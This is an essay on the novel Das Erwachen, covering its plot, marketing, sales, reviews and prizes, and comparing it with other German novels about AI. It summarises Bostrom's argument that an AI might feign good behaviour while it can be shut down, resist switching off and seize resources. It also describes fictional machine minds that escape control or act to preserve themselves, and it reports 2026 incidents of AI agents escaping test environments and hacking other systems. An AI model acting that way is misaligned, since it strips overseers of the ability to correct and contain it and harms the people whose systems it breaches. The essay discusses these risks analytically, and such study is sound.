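# The reception of Andreas Brandhorst's novel Das Erwachen

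## The novel, its warning and its sales

*Das Erwachen* ("The Awakening") is a German thriller by Andreas Brandhorst about a mind that arises in the world's computer networks and escapes human control. The Munich publisher Piper published it in autumn 2017. By then, the idea that machines might one day outthink people had spread from science fiction and a few research institutes to the newspapers, partly because of public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Piper marketed the novel as a contribution to that debate.

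Brandhorst, born in 1956 in the north German village of Sielhorst, had translated English-language fiction for decades, including many of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels. He had also written fantasy and science fiction under his own name and several pseudonyms, winning his first prize in 1983. Readers knew him mainly for space operas, large-scale adventures set in the distant future. *Das Erwachen* takes place on Earth, in a world that still has Google, Facebook and Bitcoin.

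### The story

Brandhorst's *Das Erwachen* begins in Virginia in 1943, at a rally for war bonds. Jeremy Hampstead, whom the army rejected because of a bad foot, has just spent his wedding money on bonds. He tells his fiancée, Lucy, that better calculating machines would help to win the war, and that a fast enough one would begin to think for itself. He predicts that machines will some day be everywhere, like an ocean, and that one small drop will be enough to change everything. Lucy wonders what would happen if someone like Hitler had such machines. Jeremy answers that they would not obey him because they would think too fast and too well, and Lucy asks who would then control them.

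The next scene takes place 88 years later, in 2031, when the drop arrives. It is a program of less than a megabyte in a network that carries ten million emails a second. It gets into a badly maintained server in Watamu, Kenya, infects the system files and sends out copies, which get into other computers and send out copies of their own. Specialists would call a program that spreads between machines without help a worm, but Piper calls it a virus. Somebody wrote the program to do this, so the spreading itself is not a malfunction.

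The thriller plot then begins with Axel Krohn, a 31-year-old hacker in Hamburg, formerly Aram Kaynak from Kurdistan, whom former friends have been hunting for years. He has written a tool that can take control of the European Central Bank's computers, and he wants to sell it for a million euros to a buyer he knows only as Rosebud. At the meeting place in the old harbour he finds two men shot dead. He takes a data stick from one of the bodies, runs after a figure in the rain, and catches and then loses a young woman who wants the stick. Brandhorst titles the chapter "Minus neun" ("minus nine"), so a countdown is running. The stick is the obvious candidate for the source of the virus, but Piper's free sample ends before readers find out, with Axel standing in the rain and the stick still in his pocket.

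In Piper's blurb for the e-book of Brandhorst's *Das Erwachen* (2017), Axel accidentally releases a virus that links a great many of the world's most powerful computers. Breakdowns pile up on every continent and infrastructure comes to a halt. According to an unsigned annotation in the library catalogue of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, governments blame one another. Their mistake is understandable, since a power cut looks much the same whether a hostile state or a conscious machine caused it. It becomes clear only later that a new kind of consciousness is growing in the machines, and by then humanity's fate looks sealed. Axel and Giselle, a woman whose loyalties are hard to read, work out what has happened.

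Neither Piper nor the annotator reveals the ending. Brandhorst later wrote a sequel, *Die Eskalation* ("The Escalation"), so the novel presumably leaves much unresolved.

### An accident, and Bostrom's laboratories

The machine that wakes up in stories like this one is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, defines this as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Even a very strong chess computer does not qualify, because it would also have to beat people at science, planning and persuasion. The German publisher of Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* introduced the book by saying that our future would depend on such a machine as the gorillas' future now depends on us, a comparison that has since become famous.

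In Bostrom's account, people set out to build an AI and get a machine to roughly human level, either by writing the software from scratch or by copying the structure of a brain. Such a machine can design AI, so it can improve itself, and each improved version is better at making the next improvement. Bostrom follows the mathematician I. J. Good in calling this an intelligence explosion. If it takes only days or weeks, the first system to go through it may end up so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

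What happens next depends on the system's goals. Bostrom argues that high intelligence can go together with practically any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also argues that most goals, even dull ones, would give a machine reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both would help it achieve them. A machine that understood its situation would behave well for as long as its makers could still shut it down, so observing it in the laboratory gives only limited reassurance.

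Jeremy's answer to Lucy looks naive by comparison, and Brandhorst may well have meant it to. Jeremy assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will refuse to serve a tyrant. On Bostrom's view, you can't predict from a machine's intelligence whether it will refuse, and it might disobey Hitler and everybody else too, for reasons that have nothing to do with right and wrong. Bostrom spends much of his book on Lucy's question about control.

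The two accounts differ on where the mind comes from. In Bostrom's main scenario, the system's builder has a period, perhaps a short one, in which to confine it or give it better goals. Nobody in the novel seems to have that chance. Axel doesn't know what he has released, and the governments are busy suspecting each other. Bostrom's remedies require somebody who knows that a powerful system is under construction. Brandhorst's premise has no such person, which makes for a good thriller but also makes the lesson of its warning less obvious. A laboratory can be told to be careful, but it is harder to say who should have been careful in the novel, apart from whoever wrote the virus and whoever neglected the server in Watamu.

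The idea that a computer network might wake up is old. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed it in a 1993 essay as one of the ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Bostrom discusses it briefly in *Superintelligence* and raises the natural objection that if engineers find it so hard to produce general intelligence on purpose, it would be strange for it to arise by chance. Joining a million computers provides a lot of computing power without producing a program that can think.

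Bostrom does allow for a more plausible version, though. Over many years, people might improve search engines, software agents and the rules by which programs communicate until the network had nearly everything a mind needs, and one last ingredient could then set it off. Brandhorst's plot is closer to this than the phrase "accidentally releases a virus" suggests. In the Karlsruhe annotation of the novel, AI algorithms are already in devices and online services everywhere before they outgrow their developers and become fully autonomous. On that reading, the virus is the last ingredient, and everyone had contributed to the slow preparation. Like Bostrom's version, this doesn't explain how the last ingredient would produce a mind, and a self-copying worm is a very simple thing to add.

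### How Piper presented the warning

The title page of *Das Erwachen* has the label "Thriller". In the author note to its free sample, Piper called the novel a "Wissenschaftsthriller" (science thriller), meaning a thriller set near the present that builds on current research. The note uses the term "science fiction" for Brandhorst's earlier novels. The Karlsruhe annotator, however, called *Das Erwachen* a science fiction thriller and told readers who knew his space operas to expect a book grounded in reality. Piper's label probably had a commercial purpose as well, since many people who buy thrillers never browse the science fiction shelf.

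Five quotations precede the first chapter. In one, from December 2014, Hawking says the development of true artificial intelligence could mean the end of humanity. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, expects computers to take over from slow humans to run companies more efficiently. Clive Sinclair, who developed the ZX home computers of the 1980s, thinks survival will become extremely difficult once machines surpass humans. Musk, writing on Twitter in August 2014, calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

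Musk's post originally opened by recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the novel leaves that sentence out, so its readers would not know of the link. At least one of the warnings at the front of the book therefore goes back to a work that describes a different route to the disaster.

The fifth quotation, from Google co-founder Sergey Brin in November 2002, is hardly a warning. Brin talks about HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which could gather information and reason about it. He hopes that nobody will ever have a bug like the one that led HAL to kill the crew, then adds that Google is aiming for this kind of AI and has come part of the way. Following four worried people with someone who is building such an AI is more persuasive than adding a fifth worried person would have been.

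The five quotations also rely on the speakers' reputations to persuade. None contains an argument, and none of the speakers made a career of studying how AI systems fail. Hawking was a physicist, and Sinclair invented consumer electronics. The quotations show that famous people with technical backgrounds took the danger seriously in the mid-2010s, but they are not evidence for the particular danger in the plot, a mind that emerges from linked computers.

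Piper's e-book blurb for *Das Erwachen* also presents the question of when machines will outdo us as one of the most topical in science, and assumes that they will. The blurb for the 2018 paperback promises to show how the world could change as soon as tomorrow. It quotes the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, a Cologne newspaper, which found the dystopia "frighteningly realistic", and then describes the sequel in the same words without quotation marks.

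The campaign included a free sample of the novel, which describes a program spreading through the world's badly protected networks. Until 31 October 2017, readers of the sample could enter a prize draw for a home wi-fi system that covers up to 250 square metres.

Nearly all of this wording comes from Piper or from celebrities, so it is poor evidence of what Brandhorst himself believed about the risk. Even epigraphs are often chosen for mood rather than conviction. His own opening pages are more balanced. Jeremy gives a long and rather moving speech about machines that could end poverty and war, quoting the philosopher Leibniz on sparing excellent people the drudgery of calculation. Lucy voices the doubts and has the last word in the scene, but Brandhorst doesn't make Jeremy look foolish for hoping.

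### Editions and sales

Piper first published Brandhorst's *Das Erwachen* (2017) as a large-format paperback of 735 pages, priced at 16.99 euros in Germany and 17.50 in Austria. Piper marked the book as an original edition, and there was no earlier hardcover. Hörbuch Hamburg published an audiobook. On 2 November 2018, Piper reissued the novel in the smaller, cheaper paperback format that German publishers usually use for reissues. The online shop Galaxus lists this edition at 736 pages, under crime and thrillers.

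The novel's sales are much harder to determine. Piper calls Brandhorst a "Bestsellerautor" (bestselling author) in both the e-book and paperback blurbs, but that label could rest entirely on his earlier books. In the free sample, Piper counted him among the most successful authors of our time and named two of his space novels, *Das Schiff* and *Omni*, again without giving sales figures. At least one book website has since tagged the novel itself "Bestseller book", without citing a list, week or figure.

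In Germany the word "bestseller" normally refers to the weekly list in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. *SPIEGEL-Bestseller* (2016), a list from November 2016, gives each title's rank, weeks on the list and price, but not the number of copies sold. Sebastian Fitzek's thriller *Das Paket* is at number one in hardcover fiction in its first week, at 19.99 euros, and the new Harry Potter play is in its sixth week. A book can reach number one in a quiet week with far fewer sales than it would need for tenth place before Christmas.

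The magazine also keeps separate lists for hardcovers, large-format paperbacks and pocket paperbacks. *Das Erwachen* would have competed on the large-format list in 2017 and the pocket list a year later, so even a high rank would have been only among books of the same format. Neither Piper's sample of the novel nor its paperback blurb gives a rank, though the novel may still have made the list. The paperback lists of October and November 2017 would settle the question. Without an entry from them, the evidence doesn't support calling the novel a "SPIEGEL bestseller".

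A sales figure for *Das Erwachen* alone is missing. The closest available is a claim by another publisher, Heyne, which advertised Joshua Tree's *Origin* (2025) by saying that Tree, Brandhorst and Brandon Q. Morris, all science fiction writers, had together sold millions of books. That total doesn't show how many books Brandhorst sold, since the three may have sold very different amounts, or how many of them were copies of this 2017 novel.

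Some indirect signs are favourable. The novel got a second paperback edition, an audiobook and a sequel, and publishers seldom commission sequels to books that sold poorly. The author note in a later Brandhorst thriller, about the possibility that our reality is a computer simulation, names *Das Erwachen* as one of three books with which he shaped recent German science fiction. The note is advertising, but a publisher choosing from dozens of titles will tend to pick those that readers remember. Brandhorst has also kept publishing, and in October 2026 Lukas Jenkner introduced Brandhorst's new trilogy in the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* article *Andreas Brandhorst*. This evidence is consistent with either respectable sales or a large success.

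## How reviewers judged its plausibility and its warning

The only available press verdict on *Das Erwachen* is a sentence from the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, quoted in Piper's blurb for the 2018 paperback: Brandhorst convinces with a dystopia that seems frighteningly realistic. The blurb doesn't give the reviewer's name, the date or the reasons for the verdict. Publishers tend to quote the most favourable sentence they can find, so the rest of the review could have been mostly critical.

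The German verb in the sentence, "anmutet", means something like "strikes one as". The reviewer found that the story feels real, which is high praise for a thriller, but did not say that it could happen.

The remaining evidence comes from outside the press. *Der Begriff »künstliche Intelligenz«* is an unsigned set of podcast notes on AI in books and films, with entries on novels up to 2019. It summarises Brandhorst's plot and draws a lesson from it, but doesn't assess the book's quality. One book website labels the novel "Critically acclaimed" without naming a critic.

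It is even harder to judge how well the book works as a thriller. The Cologne sentence and the podcast notes contain no opinion on its length, characters or ending, and no reader ratings are available.

This is far too little to show what critics in general thought. Fuller reviews may well exist, most likely in the science fiction press: the magazine *phantastisch!*, the websites Phantastik-Couch and Literatopia, or the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr*.

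### The collapse

The Cologne reviewer's word "realistic" could refer to the familiar brand names, the breakdown of infrastructure or the mind behind it. The breakdown is much more plausible than the mind.

*Der Begriff »künstliche Intelligenz«* also takes this most seriously. In its summary of the novel, the virus comes from a secret project to develop a program for cyber-attacks, and the mind that grows out of it claims the energy people use for everything else. Electronic door locks, heating, air conditioning, telecommunications, satellite navigation and electronic payments stop working, and the urban world collapses.

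Real programs had already caused milder versions of this. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, 376 bytes long, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. It contained no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic it generated knocked out cash machines and disrupted flights. In May 2017, a few months before Piper published the novel, the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some that ran the display boards at German railway stations. Its makers had used a break-in method leaked from the NSA, an American intelligence agency. Anyone who remembered that year's news had therefore seen a cyber-weapon slip out of its owners' control, and had good reason to find the novel's outages realistic.

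The extent of the collapse is harder to accept. Slammer infected only machines with certain Microsoft database software, and WannaCry depended on a particular flaw in Windows. Heating controllers, satellites and bank computers run many different systems, and no single flaw exposes all of them to attack. People can also repair infected computers. When another malicious program, NotPetya, crippled the shipping company Maersk in June 2017, its staff reinstalled about 45,000 PCs in roughly ten days.

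Maersk's staff could make repairs without anything intelligent working against them. A machine mind could search for new flaws and undo the repairs, which would explain why the novel's failures spread so widely and last. The worldwide collapse is therefore believable only if such a mind is believable.

The mind's drive to acquire energy has some support in Bostrom's argument that most goals would give a machine reasons to gather resources, but the details are odd. A door lock uses very little electricity, and the infected computers are already plugged in. A mind that exists in the network would also need power stations and data cables, and both depend on staff who have to get to work. A clever machine would therefore have good reason to keep basic services running, at least at first. The podcast notes summarize the plot in only a paragraph, so Brandhorst may address this somewhere in his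 735 pages.

### From linked computers to a mind

The plot depends most on linked computers becoming a mind with aims of its own. *Der Begriff »künstliche Intelligenz«* argues against this, though in a general passage on AI and not in the entry on Brandhorst. It disagrees with people who think computers might develop a mind by themselves once their computing power exceeds the brain's, arguing that computers cannot learn and only work through the programs people give them. It also argues that computers probably cannot keep getting more powerful, since physics limits how small and fast processors can become.

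Neither reason holds up. Computers could already learn when the novel came out. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and beat the company's earlier champion programs. The podcast writer also describes another novel, Karl Olsberg's *Mirror*, as resting on existing machine learning. The limit on processors matters little because Brandhorst's machine mind grows by taking over more computers and doesn't need faster ones.

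The podcast writer also reports that many experts think people would have to understand their own minds before they could build an artificial one. That is a reasonable objection to a plan for copying the brain. It applies less to a mind that nobody designs, since human brains evolved without anyone understanding them.

A better objection is that learning needs more than computing power. AlphaGo Zero's makers gave it a learning procedure and a goal (winning), and it had millions of practice games. Brandhorst's virus has many computers and a tendency to copy itself, but the available summaries don't explain what the computers would be learning or what would count as getting better at it.

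Evolution is probably the novel's best defence. If a program copies itself with occasional errors, and some of the altered copies spread better than others, useful changes will build up without a designer. The biologist Thomas Ray tested this around 1990 with Tierra, a simulated computer memory full of short self-copying programs. Tierra soon produced programs that nobody had written, first shorter ones that copied faster and then parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions.

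But Ray had to add the errors deliberately, because ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly. The programs in Tierra evolved to be good at copying themselves, which doesn't require understanding the world. Ray later ran a version across a network of real computers, hoping the programs would become much more complex, but nothing close to a mind evolved. A worm that evolved in the same way would most likely just get better at spreading.

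Distance is a smaller problem for a mind spread over the planet. A message from Hamburg to Sydney and back takes roughly a quarter of a second, far longer than a signal needs to cross a brain, but such a mind could do most of its thinking locally and exchange only results. It would then work more like a large organisation than a single brain, and it is unclear whether it would have one set of aims.

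The plot is more believable if the infected computers already contain capable AI, as the Karlsruhe catalogue annotation suggests. The virus would then only have to connect systems that people had already trained, rather than create intelligence itself. This reading has become more plausible since 2017, because anyone can now download a capable language model and run it on a server, and a worm could in principle use one. However, it changes the story, because most of the machine's intelligence would come from the companies that trained the models, and the virus would extend its reach.

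This leaves open whether the machine would be conscious. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's institute for technology assessment, ITAS, put that question to twelve experts in its podcast series *Selbstbewusste KI*. Several episode titles cast doubt on Brandhorst's premise. The title of the episode with Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, translates as "No consciousness without life", and that of the episode with Ralf Otte as "There is no mind in today's AI".

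If Fuchs is right, nothing could wake up in a computer network in the sense that Brandhorst's title implies. The danger would remain, because a system can pursue a goal and break into computers without feeling anything. Consciousness makes the machine mind a better character, but the collapse in the novel requires only a capable system with goals.

In *Der Begriff »künstliche Intelligenz«*, the podcast writer praises Daniel Suarez's American thriller *Daemon* as strikingly well thought out, because its network of simple programs needs no superintelligence and people could already build it. The entry on *Das Erwachen* does not praise that novel's technical basis. The omission might be an accident, but it fits the writer's general doubt that a mind could arise in computers unaided.

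### The warning

In the available comments, no reviewer says directly whether Brandhorst persuades or lectures. The verb "überzeugt" ("convinces") in the Cologne sentence is stock praise in German reviews and usually means that the book succeeds, so it is weak evidence of whether the reviewer came away worried about AI.

The podcast writer did take a warning from the novel, but not the one in its epigraphs, where Hawking, Musk and others worry about machines that surpass people. *Der Begriff »künstliche Intelligenz«* warns about dependence: if people's survival requires everything to be in one network, civilisation becomes very fragile, and cutting the power is enough to bring it down.

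This second warning is easier to defend. It holds even if a machine mind is impossible, since a hostile state, a solar storm or a bad software update could also take down a network. People can also act on it, for example by keeping cash in circulation and fitting door locks that open by hand. The worry about superior machines may be just as serious, but manual locks do little to reduce that danger. A reader could easily finish the novel convinced of the first danger and think the story had made a case for the second.

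Vivid stories are especially likely to cause this sort of mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first description includes every flood that fits the second. The added detail made the disaster easier to imagine. *Das Erwachen* has several hundred pages of added detail, including a named town in Kenya for the first infected server. Each extra step makes the story more convincing but the whole sequence less probable.

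The same psychology can also lead people to take a new danger too lightly. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (Heil, 2024), an interview for a technology assessment journal, Olsberg, whose real name is Karl von Wendt, pointed out that Kahneman had signed one of the expert appeals about AI risk shortly before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Von Wendt said Kahneman was not an AI expert but knew a great deal about the mental weaknesses that make it hard to judge new and far-reaching risks. A novel may help with that by getting people to consider a danger they would otherwise ignore, but neither the novel nor a reviewer's feeling that it is realistic can show how likely the danger is.

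In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters recounted that December. These incidents make it less far-fetched that an AI system could break into computers beyond its makers' control, as one does in the novel, but they do not support the idea that a virus could give rise to a mind. Companies had built and were running these agents, so the incidents are closer to Bostrom's scenario of an AI developed in a laboratory than to Brandhorst's, in which one arises by accident.

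They could also have prompted critics to return to the novel, as could the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but no reassessment from 2023 to 2026 has been found. In October 2026 the Stuttgarter Zeitung described Brandhorst's new trilogy as closer to the present than it first appears, but it was judging only the new books.

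## Prize results and its place among German-language novels about AI

*Das Erwachen* won neither of the two main German science fiction prizes, but it reached the ballot for one of them, the 2018 Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis. The results in the American science fiction magazine Locus, *2018 Kurd Laßwitz Preis* (2018), list eleven novels, starting with the winner, Michael Marrak's *Der Kanon mechanischer Seelen* ("The Canon of Mechanical Souls"). The other ten are in alphabetical order by author, so the position of *Das Erwachen* as third on the page doesn't show that it came third. A report on the fan news site File 770, *2018 Kurd Laßwitz Preis* (2018), lists only the winners. Neither source gives the novel's rank or points, so it could have come anywhere from second to eleventh. The prize's website keeps the results of earlier years and should have the ranking.

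The voters can't have objected to the subject of AI. Marrak's novel is set in a distant future where machines and household objects have souls. Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand*, about a country run by algorithms, was on the same ballot, and Uwe Hermann's "Das Internet der Dinge" ("The Internet of Things") won the short story prize.

### What a place on the ballot is worth

A small group of people nominates novels for the prize. The voters are authors, translators, editors, publishers, artists and specialist journalists who work professionally in Germany, Austria and Switzerland (Kurd Laßwitz Preis, 2026). They first propose titles from the previous year. In 2026, the year of the most recent results, 87 of them made 534 proposals. The most frequently proposed titles went onto the ballot, a preselection committee added five more and two nominees declined, which left 86 nominations in ten categories.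 Specialist juries decided two categories. For the other eight, 290 people received ballot papers and 116 took part.

People made 94 proposals for best novel, covering 41 books, and ten books reached the ballot. If those were the ten most often proposed, the last of them had at most six proposals, because the other 31 books had at least one each. In the final vote, 91 people awarded 961 points. Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham* won with 204, about a fifth of the total, and the tenth-placed novel got 47. The option "no prize" received ten points.

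These figures are from 2026, when participation was the highest ever in the first round and the second highest in the final vote, so the 2018 numbers were probably smaller. A place on the 2018 ballot suggests that a handful of professionals considered *Das Erwachen* one of the best science fiction novels of the year, and that the committee saw no reason to exclude it. That is real recognition, especially for a book that Piper sold as a thriller. The nomination doesn't show how many people bought the book or whether the voters believed its account of AI, since they could admire the novel even if they found the machine mind absurd.

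Only the first-placed work wins the Kurd Laßwitz Preis, so a high rank would be informative but wouldn't be an award. The prize includes no money.

### The other prize

The Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis, awarded by the Science Fiction Club Deutschland (SFCD), is by contrast a committee prize. SFCD's *The German Science Fiction Award (Information in English)* describes the committee as volunteers who try to read all the science fiction published in German. To be eligible, a novel must have been written in German and first released by a professional publisher in the previous year. The winner gets 1,000 euros and a medal. A small group that has read nearly everything might notice a little-known book that a large electorate would miss, but a larger vote depends less on the tastes of a few people.

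The committee gave its 2018 novel prize to *QualityLand*. It is unclear whether it also nominated *Das Erwachen*, but the 2018 list of placings on the club's website would show this. A nomination would mean more here than on the Kurd-Laßwitz ballot, because the committee's lists were shorter at the time. File 770's *2017 Deutsche Science Fiction Preis Shortlist* (2017) lists six novels for that year and five for the year before, whereas Locus' *2017 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2017) lists thirteen. With so few places, the lack of a nomination would be only weak evidence that the committee disliked the book.

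The BookBrainz database entry *Andreas Brandhorst (German SF and F writer and translator)* lists a fourth place in the 2019 Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis and a Kurd-Laßwitz nomination in the same year, without naming a book. Both must be for something that first appeared in 2018, though they could easily be mistaken for results for *Das Erwachen*. Piper reissued that novel in November 2018, but a reissue doesn't make a book eligible again. The entry lists nothing for 2018, but this is weak evidence that there were no results that year, since it also omits the prizes that Brandhorst won.

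### Brandhorst's earlier wins

Brandhorst won his first prize, a Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis for a short story, in 1983. *Das Artefakt* won the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis in 2013. *Das Schiff* won it in 2016 and also won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, as File 770 (2016) reported. *Omni* won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis in 2017 and was shortlisted for the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis, but lost to the first volume of Dirk van den Boom's *Die Welten der Skiir*.

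By that standard, Brandhorst did worse in 2018. All three winning novels are far-future space adventures, so perhaps voters preferred his space fiction. They may also have been reluctant to give him the same prize three years running, or may have liked Marrak's book better. The points would help to choose between these explanations, because they would show whether he lost narrowly or by a wide margin. A dislike of stories about AI is the least likely explanation, because *Das Schiff*, in which intelligent machines run the Earth and send probes to the stars, won both prizes.

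The 2018 nomination may partly reflect Brandhorst's reputation, because people who had voted for him in 2016 and 2017 would have looked out for his next book.

The two prizes also often went to different novels. Both went to *Das Schiff* in 2016, but their winners differed in each of the next three years. In 2019 the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis went to Andreas Eschbach's *NSA*, according to Locus' *2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2019), while the club's committee chose Tom Hillenbrand's *Hologrammatica*. Because the winners differed so often, failing to win is weak evidence about a book's quality.

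### Five other novels about AI

*Das Erwachen* appeared at the start of a run of prominent German-language novels about AI. The run also included *QualityLand* (published the same autumn), Hillenbrand's *Hologrammatica* (2018), Frank Schätzing's *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* ("The Tyranny of the Butterfly", 2018), Raphaela Edelbauer's *DAVE* (2021) and Theresa Hannig's *Pantopia* (2022).

| Novel | How the AI arises | What it wants | Can people control it? | Prizes |
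|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Das Erwachen* | A virus links computers around the world | Energy that people need | Nobody realises in time that there is anything to control | On the Kurd-Laßwitz ballot, 2018 |
| *QualityLand* | Companies build and sell it | Mostly what its owners want | Owners can, customers can't | Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis, 2018 |
| *Hologrammatica* | People built one to deal with climate change | Part of the mystery | Governments have banned such systems, perhaps in vain | Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis, 2019 |
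| *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings* | A Californian company builds it | It is supposed to solve humanity's great problems | The company loses its grip | Neither German science fiction prize |
| *DAVE* | Programmers in a sealed complex try to create it | Depends on the personality they give it | That is the builders' hope | Austrian Book Prize, 2021 |
| *Pantopia* | A mistake in a share-trading program | To survive, by making the world fairer | It works with people | Eighth in the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis, 2023 |

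The endings are harder to compare, and the publisher does not reveal how *Das Erwachen* ends. In *QualityLand*, an android wins the presidential election and is then assassinated. Hannig's readers know early on that the title's world republic will come about, so the suspense lies in how it does. Hillenbrand continued his story in two more volumes and Brandhorst continued his in a sequel, so neither can have resolved everything in the first book.

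Readers and prize voters did not always favour the same novels. Schätzing probably reached the largest audience of the six authors, since his book went to number one on the SPIEGEL hardcover list, but it won neither science fiction prize. Edelbauer won Austria's main prize for literary fiction, but the science fiction club's award for that year's novels went to Sven Haupt, according to Locus' *2022 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2022). Locus' *2023 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2023) lists Hannig in eighth place, two places above a later space novel by Brandhorst. As is usual for a well-liked genre novel, *Das Erwachen* was noticed by people in the field but apparently won no prize outside it. It also had some support from librarians. The catalogue note at KIT-Bibliothek in Karlsruhe ends with "Überall empfohlen" ("recommended everywhere"), a standard phrase in German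 library reviewing for books that libraries of any size might buy.

### Warnings about superintelligence

Three of the six novels, those by Brandhorst, Hillenbrand and Schätzing, warn of a machine that outgrows its makers. Brandhorst's is the only one in which nobody was trying to build the machine.

In *Die Tyrannei des Schmetterlings*, a Californian sheriff investigating a woman's death finds a research site in the mountains, where a technology company runs a supercomputer called A.R.E.S. The machine has opened a way into parallel universes, and the company has been bringing back inventions from them. This premise is much wilder than anything known of Brandhorst's plot, but the novel's account of responsibility is simpler. Its warning is addressed to people like the company's rich founder, who wanted a machine that could solve humanity's problems, switched it on and profited from results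 he didn't fully understand.

*Hologrammatica* is set near the end of the 21st century, decades after an AI built to deal with climate change got out of control. Governments have since outlawed such systems. The detective Galahad Singh is looking for a missing computer expert and begins to suspect that his opponent isn't human. This lets Hillenbrand ask how anyone would enforce a ban on software and how they would know if it had failed. *Das Erwachen* seems to raise the same problem of detection, since governments blame one another for the outages, but Brandhorst's world has no agency or law to deal with it. On this point, Hillenbrand's book is more useful to someone worried about AI, even though it is set much further in the future.

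### Satire on algorithms

The AI in *QualityLand* is unpleasant because it mostly does what its owners intended. According to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, algorithms have optimised work, leisure and relationships. The hero, Peter Arbeitsloser (his surname means "unemployed"), scraps machines for a living and increasingly feels that something is wrong with his life. The novel also features drones that are afraid of flying and combat robots with post-traumatic stress.

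The plot starts when the country's dominant online shop, which sends people what they want before they order it, sends Peter a pink vibrator in the shape of a dolphin. He tries to return it, but the shop can't accept the return without admitting that its profile of him is wrong, and the same profile determines much of the rest of his life. The conflict comes from a faulty prediction that the company has no interest in correcting, and it doesn't require a superintelligence.

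Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, argued in a 2021 article in *AI & Society* that conscious or rebellious machines in fiction are dramatic devices and metaphors, and that taking them literally distracts from real harms such as surveillance, scoring and discrimination. By her standard, which favors stories like Kling's, his novel is about AI and Brandhorst's is about human fears.

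She is right that a machine mind makes good drama whether or not it is possible, and that Peter's troubles were much closer to daily life in 2017 than Axel Krohn's. But her argument proves less than it seems to, because a machine needn't be conscious or rebellious to be dangerous. Fiction that gets the psychology of machines wrong may still be about a real danger. The two warnings also call for different remedies, since a right of appeal against automated decisions would solve Peter's problem but not Axel's.

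### A benevolent accident

*Pantopia* is the most interesting of the five to compare with *Das Erwachen* because the two stories start in nearly the same way. Patricia Jung and Henry Shevek want to write a program that makes money on the stock exchange, but a mistake in their code produces the first general AI, Einbug. Like Brandhorst's machine mind, Einbug arises by accident and acts to preserve itself. But it concludes that it can survive only if it changes the world for the better, so it joins its makers in founding a republic meant to replace nation states and guarantee human rights. One of its tools is a pricing system that includes the damage goods do to people and the environment.

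The machines in the two novels have similar origins and a similar wish to survive, but the result is a collapse in Brandhorst's novel and a utopia in Hannig's. This fits Bostrom's view that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Neither plot is evidence for its outcome, because Brandhorst and Hannig each chose the machine's goals.

Hannig's plot also avoids a difficulty in Brandhorst's, since Einbug works with the people it depends on for electricity. But that reason for treating them well may not last. Bostrom's worry about machines that behave well only while they must applies to Einbug as much as to any other machine. Once a machine can maintain its own hardware, it no longer has to treat people well, so a utopia of this kind needs a machine that cares about people for their own sake.

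### Consciousness, reprogramming, world domination

The Germanist Hans Esselborn wrote an essay on the sore points of AI novels for *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, a yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2024). His subtitle lists consciousness, reprogramming and world domination. These topics are useful for examining these six books, though the analysis below is not his.

Consciousness matters most in *DAVE*. The programmer Syz lives in a closed-off complex where everyone's work serves one computer, which is meant to acquire a human mind, and he becomes the model for its personality. Brandhorst's premise requires a machine with enough computing power to become conscious by itself, while Edelbauer treats why that would ever happen as a difficult philosophical problem. *DAVE* doesn't fit well into any of the three groups above because its main subject is the people who want such a machine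 and what they give up for it.

The novels differ most over reprogramming. In *DAVE*, Syz's colleagues want to determine the AI's character before it wakes. In *QualityLand*, Peter Arbeitsloser seeks reprogramming as a dissatisfied customer who wants someone to correct his data. In *Das Erwachen*, it is too late to reprogram the AI by the time anyone thinks of it.

In the same yearbook, the novelist Dietmar Dath discusses a related idea from Lyda Morehouse's American novel *Welcome to Boy.net*, in which a conference on the Moon has ruled that a program is truly intelligent only if it can resist revision. By this standard, a personality that can be replaced by changing a few settings was never real. Brandhorst's machine mind would probably pass this test. But the test is a poor guide to consciousness and would better indicate danger, since a system that feels nothing can still have a reason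 to protect its goals.

In several of the books, the machine gains power with people's consent. They vote for it in *QualityLand* and join its republic in *Pantopia*. A machine takes power against people's will only in the books written as warnings. Judith and Christian Vogt, two science fiction writers who also contributed to Wylutzki and Kettlitz, consider it fairly unlikely that an AI would destroy humanity out of malice, a hunger for power or a wish for freedom. They see a greater danger in a system that pursues a carelessly worded task to the end, as in the familiar example of an AI that turns the planet's resources into paper clips. Brandhorst's plot is compatible with either explanation, because a machine could take the energy people depend on out of hatred or because it needs electricity.

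The Vogts also point out that when a program follows fixed rules, the programmer has already made its decisions. This suits Kling's satire well, because there is always a company to blame, but it is a poor fit for *Das Erwachen*, where nobody decided what the mind that emerged from a human-written virus would do.

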